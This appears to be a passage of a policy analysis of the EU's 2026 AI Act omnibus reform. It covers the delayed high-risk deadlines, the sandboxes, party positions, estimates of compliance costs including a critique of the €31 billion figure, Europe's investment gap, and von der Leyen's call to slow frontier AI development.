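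Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates and had largely agreed on them by March 2026, according to William Fry's *EU AI Act Omnibus deal reached*. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March, with 569 votes in favour according to Hyperight's *EU’s “Digital Omnibus” Passes*. Parliament also wanted stricter conditions on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, in line with the opinion of the EU's data protection authorities, according to Mandarà and Gogni's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final law allows more companies to use such data for this purpose, but only where it is "strictly necessary". Lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

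The talks stalled in late April over products that already have their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin.

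| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| A working sandbox for every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The sandbox delay partly undermines the help for start-ups. Authorities have three months to answer an application. If a country waits until the deadline to open its sandbox, a company that applies on the first day might not hear back until November 2027, a month before the duties for hiring tools begin. Some preparation is under way. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes a pilot project that simulates a sandbox.

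The omnibus also allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox. It would cover AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems built into very large platforms or search engines. A start-up that builds on another company's model would normally have to use a national sandbox.

Lawmakers treated machinery differently from other products. They moved AI in machinery from the main AI Act regime to the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standards, says the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. Medical devices and other products stay under the AI Act, but the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit because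 the product's own law already gives equal or better protection. How much duplication the spin-off avoids will depend on what the Commission decides.

The final text contains no general instruction to enforce the Act in a way that favours innovation. The closest it comes is a recital, an explanatory paragraph with no binding force of its own, which calls for authorities to avoid overlaps and conflicting interpretations so that innovation is possible. The Act already contained a stronger provision in Article 57, which requires authorities to use their discretion in sandbox projects "with the objective of supporting innovation", but within the limits of the law.

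### Too little relief or too little protection

The EPP Group wanted to give companies more time to comply and fewer overlapping rules. In the EPP Group's *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026), Arba Kokalari, Parliament's negotiator, argued that strict or unclear rules may discourage companies from adding safe, useful AI features. Axel Voss, who negotiated for the group in the civil liberties committee, promised lower costs. The group wanted existing industry rules to apply to products, so that each business would face one framework. It achieved this for machinery but not for medical devices. The argument for more time was stronger, because companies would otherwise have had to comply before the standards were finished. But the standards were late because of poor preparation, which doesn't show that the duties themselves are too heavy.

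Ehler has made no known public statement on the research exemption, sandboxes or the omnibus, and the group's statement does not quote him. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists opinions from three committees, and ITRE is not one of them. He is connected to the reform through his group and his general argument for simpler rules. The omnibus is mixed when judged by his March 2025 complaint about delegated acts under the Green Deal. It removes some of the Commission's powers to write detailed AI rules, but the relief for products depends on new delegated acts.

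The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), a group to the right of the EPP, thought the relief too small. *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators*, a statement the group issued after a parliamentary vote that preceded the May deal, called the compromise necessary but insufficient, though the group supported it. Piotr Müller, one of the group's coordinators, said the compromise left the administrative burden, the legal complexity and the effect on smaller businesses unresolved. The group accused the EPP and the liberal Renew group of talking about competitiveness and then voting against improvements, but its statement does not identify the rejected proposals, so the charge is hard to check. Its broader complaint has some basis in the final law, which keeps most of the high-risk requirements and still applies them to small companies.

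Others worried about weaker protection. Before the Commission published its proposal, some civil society groups warned that reopening digital laws could start a wider rollback, and BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* calls the result a retreat from the EU's "regulation-first" approach. The final text partly addresses this concern by keeping a public register entry for systems whose providers claim an exemption from the high-risk class, and by requiring any relief for products to preserve the overall level of protection.

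The delay harms the people the Act was meant to protect. Employers using software to rank job applicants have sixteen more months before the AI Act requires them to tell applicants about it. A grace period can extend this further, because a supplier that first sells a high-risk system before the duties begin can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Most software changes often, so many products will probably lose this exemption fairly soon, but a supplier with an outdated hiring tool has a reason not to redesign it.

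## Whether regulation is what holds European AI back

Lawmakers passed the omnibus because they thought the AI Act required too much of companies too soon. Many in industry go further and see regulation as a main reason Europe trails the United States and China in AI. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director general of DIGITALEUROPE, made that case in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026). She argued that makers of machines and medical devices already follow strict safety laws, that nobody has found harm serious enough to justify another layer of rules, and that compliance uses up money companies could invest in AI.

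Her best example is a factory whose machines kept stopping at night because animals set off the light barriers that protect workers. The manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but dropped the project after looking at the AI Act's requirements. Regulation did stop a useful product here. But a camera that mistakes a person for an animal could leave a machine running with someone inside it, so some proof of safety seems reasonable.

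### Other explanations

Uuk and Tamkivi (2025), in *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, blame ordinary bureaucracy and a fragmented market. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, and Sten Tamkivi is a partner at the venture fund Plural. They point out that a founder in Estonia can start a company online in ten minutes for about €200, while a founder in Belgium pays a notary over €1,000, has to visit a bank in person and may wait weeks. Each national border then makes it harder to hire, raise money and serve customers. They argue that AI safeguards hardly affect such founders, because the safety duties for the most capable models fall on about ten very rich companies.

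That is right about those models, but Uuk and Tamkivi do not discuss the high-risk duties, which a ten-person company selling hiring software will have to meet. Their article is a good answer to large developers who want less model testing, but only a partial answer to DIGITALEUROPE.

Another explanation is that EU laws overlap. Philipp Hacker, Robert Kilian and Jana Costas examined this in *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a November 2025 study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Costas's part draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society. The researchers chose a varied group of interviewees, so the study can show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are.

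The online bank N26 said the AI Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German banking rules. Tiplu, a medical software company, said human oversight was the only really new requirement. The software company SAP expected to have to report the same incident under several laws. If a bank already does nine-tenths of the work, the Act requires little that is new, and most of the extra cost comes from proving the same thing twice. Authorities could remove that cost by accepting one set of documents, without lowering protection.

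The study does not rank overlap as worse than the Act itself. Interviewees also complained about vague risk categories, heavy documentation and missing guidance. Most supported the Act's aims, and SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones. Hacker and Kilian proposed moving AI in hiring, credit and insurance into separate laws for those sectors, and letting existing product laws take over AI safety. If a product law had not been updated by August 2028, the products it covers would fall back under the AI Act. The omnibus made a similar change only for machinery.

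In *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni (2025) argues that Europe needs both firm rules and an industrial policy. She sees the main obstacles as scarce risk capital, fragmented markets and dependence on American cloud companies, so she thinks deregulation would remove protections without solving these problems. She wants public money to attract private investors, and a European supply of chips, cloud services and computing power. But she concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, deters founders and investors before they start. If so, the law can deter them even where compliance costs little.

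### What compliance costs a company

Much of the industry case relies on Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to a venture capital firm. They interviewed 23 organisations with between 5 and 4,000 employees, including the French model developer Mistral. AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of managers' time. One medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000, and legal technology companies reported €200,000 to €300,000 a year. Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government’s bid to water down AI Act* (2025) summarised these estimates as €200,000 a year.

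These are mostly companies' forecasts about duties that had not yet begun, under unfinished standards. Kilian also has a stake in the subject, since he sits on the German AI Association's board and runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. He also co-wrote the Bertelsmann study, which the association supported, so the two studies are not independent of each other.

The official estimates are similar to industry's. The think tank CEPS led a study of the costs for the Commission and restated the main figures in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). A company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, reports that the same study put the total first-year cost for one high-risk product at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company of 50 people.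 Industry and the Commission's advisers therefore disagree less about how much an unprepared company would pay than about how many companies will face those costs.

Bonefeld-Dahl gives higher figures, estimating that a company of 50 people would pay €320,000 to €600,000 initially, then up to €150,000 a year. Her €320,000 appears to be the top of the official range, rounded up. Her €600,000 appears to be the sum of €300,000, €200,000 and €100,000 from the interviews by Kilian and colleagues, but different companies gave those numbers and some were yearly costs. An initial cost of €200,000 to €300,000 has better support. All these estimates predate the final omnibus, which should lower costs somewhat for small companies by simplifying their paperwork.

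### The €31 billion figure

Bonefeld-Dahl's headline gives a cost of €31 billion, which her article never explains. The same figure appears in Benjamin Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), a report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed rushing into AI regulation. Mueller estimated that the Commission's draft would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. According to ITIF's summary of the report, published under the same title (2021), the analysis leaves out the effect of deterring investors. The 20% therefore probably describes money that companies divert to compliance, not investment lost because investors stay away.

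Mueller based the estimate on the CEPS study, and CEPS objected within two months. The study had found that compliance raises the cost of a high-risk system by up to 17% if the company starts from nothing. Mueller had apparently applied that 17% to all AI investment in Europe through 2025. But CEPS assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, and many companies already test their products and keep records without being legally required to.

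With a 10% share, Mueller's €31 billion falls to about €3 billion over five years, before subtracting the work that companies would do anyway. CEPS was defending its own study, but anyone can check this correction. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission also called the estimate flawed, while the Center for Data Innovation stood by it. DIGITALEUROPE's newer estimate of €3.3 billion a year comes to €16.5 billion over five years, about half the figure in its director's headline.

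### How many companies pay

The 10% assumption looks low for start-ups. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, with money from the Bavarian government, gathered public descriptions of the products of 628 German AI start-ups. It used votes from five language models to assign each product a risk class, and legal experts reviewed the results. Of the 559 start-ups it could classify, 25.4% had a high-risk product, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% had almost no duties under the Act.

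The institute compares its figure of 25.4% for high-risk start-ups with the Commission's forecast that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk. But it classified each start-up by its riskiest product, so a company with nine harmless tools and one risky one counts as high-risk. Both figures could be right, since one is a share of companies and the other a share of applications. Even a high-risk share of 25% would reduce Mueller's total to less than €8 billion.

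An earlier survey, Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), had more alarming results. The 113 European start-ups surveyed judged a third to a half of their systems to be high-risk, and 16% were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. They were responding to a draft of the Act, before lawmakers had settled the exemption for minor tasks. The law firm Burges Salmon pointed out that moving abroad would not free a company from the Act if it still sold its systems in Europe.

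The burden is heavy for a small company that really is high-risk. In the appliedAI data, the median amount a start-up had raised was between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, depending on the risk class. A first-year bill of €216,000 to €319,000 would take roughly 9–22% of that. Several companies in the Bertelsmann interviews said that they or their customers avoid high-risk uses altogether.

### Capital, computing power and timing

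Europe is far behind the two leaders. Csernatoni takes the first two rows below from the Draghi report, and the third comes from the Commission's 2025 strategy for AI in science.

| Measure | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital for AI, 2023 | $8 billion | $68 billion | $15 billion |
| Share of foundation models since 2017 | at most 12% | 73% | 15% |
| Share of AI computing capacity | under 5% | 75% | 15% |

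The investment figures are old for a fast-moving field. Bonefeld-Dahl put the EU at 7.5% of global AI investment in March 2026, without naming a source. In September 2026 most leading AI developers were still outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

The AI Act is hard to blame for most of this gap because it entered into force in August 2024, after the investment in the table, and its high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. But investors may have seen the law coming, and older rules may have contributed. Csernatoni reports that many technology companies and researchers think the EU's data protection law keeps them from getting the large data sets they need for training. She replies that strict privacy rules encourage people to share better data, but she gives no measurements.

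Compliance costs are also small compared with the investment gap. If companies put the entire €3.3 billion a year that DIGITALEUROPE attributes to compliance into AI ventures instead, they would close about 6% of the 2023 gap in venture capital with the United States. The true effect of regulation could be larger, because a rule can deter an investment worth much more than the cost of complying. The appliedAI institute found no sign of this. High-risk start-ups had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €5.7 million for low-risk ones. But its funding data end in July 2024, just before the Act entered into force, so they cannot show whether the Act has deterred investment since then.

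Csernatoni credits American and Chinese dominance to state-backed investment, but her main American example, the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, is private. The public funding she describes behind the internet and GPS shows that governments can lay the foundations for an industry, but not that European public funds could replace private investors today.

### Whether clear rules help sales

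Supporters of the Act expect it to build trust, because a hospital is more likely to buy software that has passed a known set of checks. Established health and legal technology companies told Kilian and colleagues that regulation might help them in this way, but younger companies mostly saw it as a barrier.

In the Bertelsmann interviews, legal uncertainty was already slowing some sales. Empion, which makes recruitment software, said that customers hesitate to use AI for fear of breaking the law later, though it could usually reassure them. Tiplu had seen tenders that required a product to meet any law that might apply in future, which no seller can honestly promise. The forklift maker Jungheinrich trusted Adobe and Microsoft to take their obligations seriously but found major shortcomings among smaller suppliers. If other buyers share its view, large American companies will be the first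 to benefit from trust in regulated AI.

These interviews took place in autumn 2025, before the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026. Clearer guidance may have since reassured some buyers. None of the studies measured sales. Uuk and Tamkivi cite a survey in which 62–87% of experts agreed that outside assessment of general-purpose models reduces serious risks, but safer models do not necessarily sell better.

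### Where Ehler agrees with the critics

Ehler's remedies are close to those of people who defend the AI Act. Like Uuk and Tamkivi, he wants a deeper internal market, and his demand for more research money fits Csernatoni's call for public investment. But Csernatoni approves of a publicly coordinated AI strategy, while Ehler distrusts central steering by the Commission.

More research money would not solve the whole capital problem. *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act Market Analysis*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), describes a chronic shortage of late-stage venture capital, the large sums that proven start-ups need to expand abroad. Research grants mostly help earlier. Ehler is not known to have said how much AI rules contribute to Europe's gap with its rivals.

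His party in Germany has been more direct. In March 2025 the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, then negotiating a coalition, discussed revising the Act to make it more "innovation-friendly", according to a leaked memo that Sifted described. Start-up founders welcomed this, but Jonas Andrulis of the AI company Aleph Alpha worried that a revision would take time and create new uncertainty. Sifted's account does not connect Ehler to the plan.

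### The debate on AI dangers in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the EU debate widened from the burden of regulation to include the danger of the most powerful AI models. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president and a member of Ehler's party, gave her State of the Union address that month. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported her saying that the EU would convene AI labs to discuss how public authorities could help them slow the development of the most advanced models. Her Commission had proposed the omnibus ten months earlier.

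The two policies are compatible. Pacing concerns a few very large developers, while the omnibus mostly helps companies that sell high-risk systems, many of them small. But politicians who ask for lighter AI rules now have to say which rules they mean, because the case for reducing a hospital start-up's paperwork does not support reducing the testing of a frontier model.

Pacing AI development could give European developers time to catch up if it included the American and Chinese leaders, but it would widen the gap if it bound only European companies. Euronews reported that members of the European Parliament gave von der Leyen's idea a mixed reception, and sceptics noted how few of the leading developers are European. The EU can set conditions for models on its own market, as the AI Act already does, but a meeting with the labs will slow development only if they cooperate. It is unclear whether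 Ehler has taken a position on pacing.
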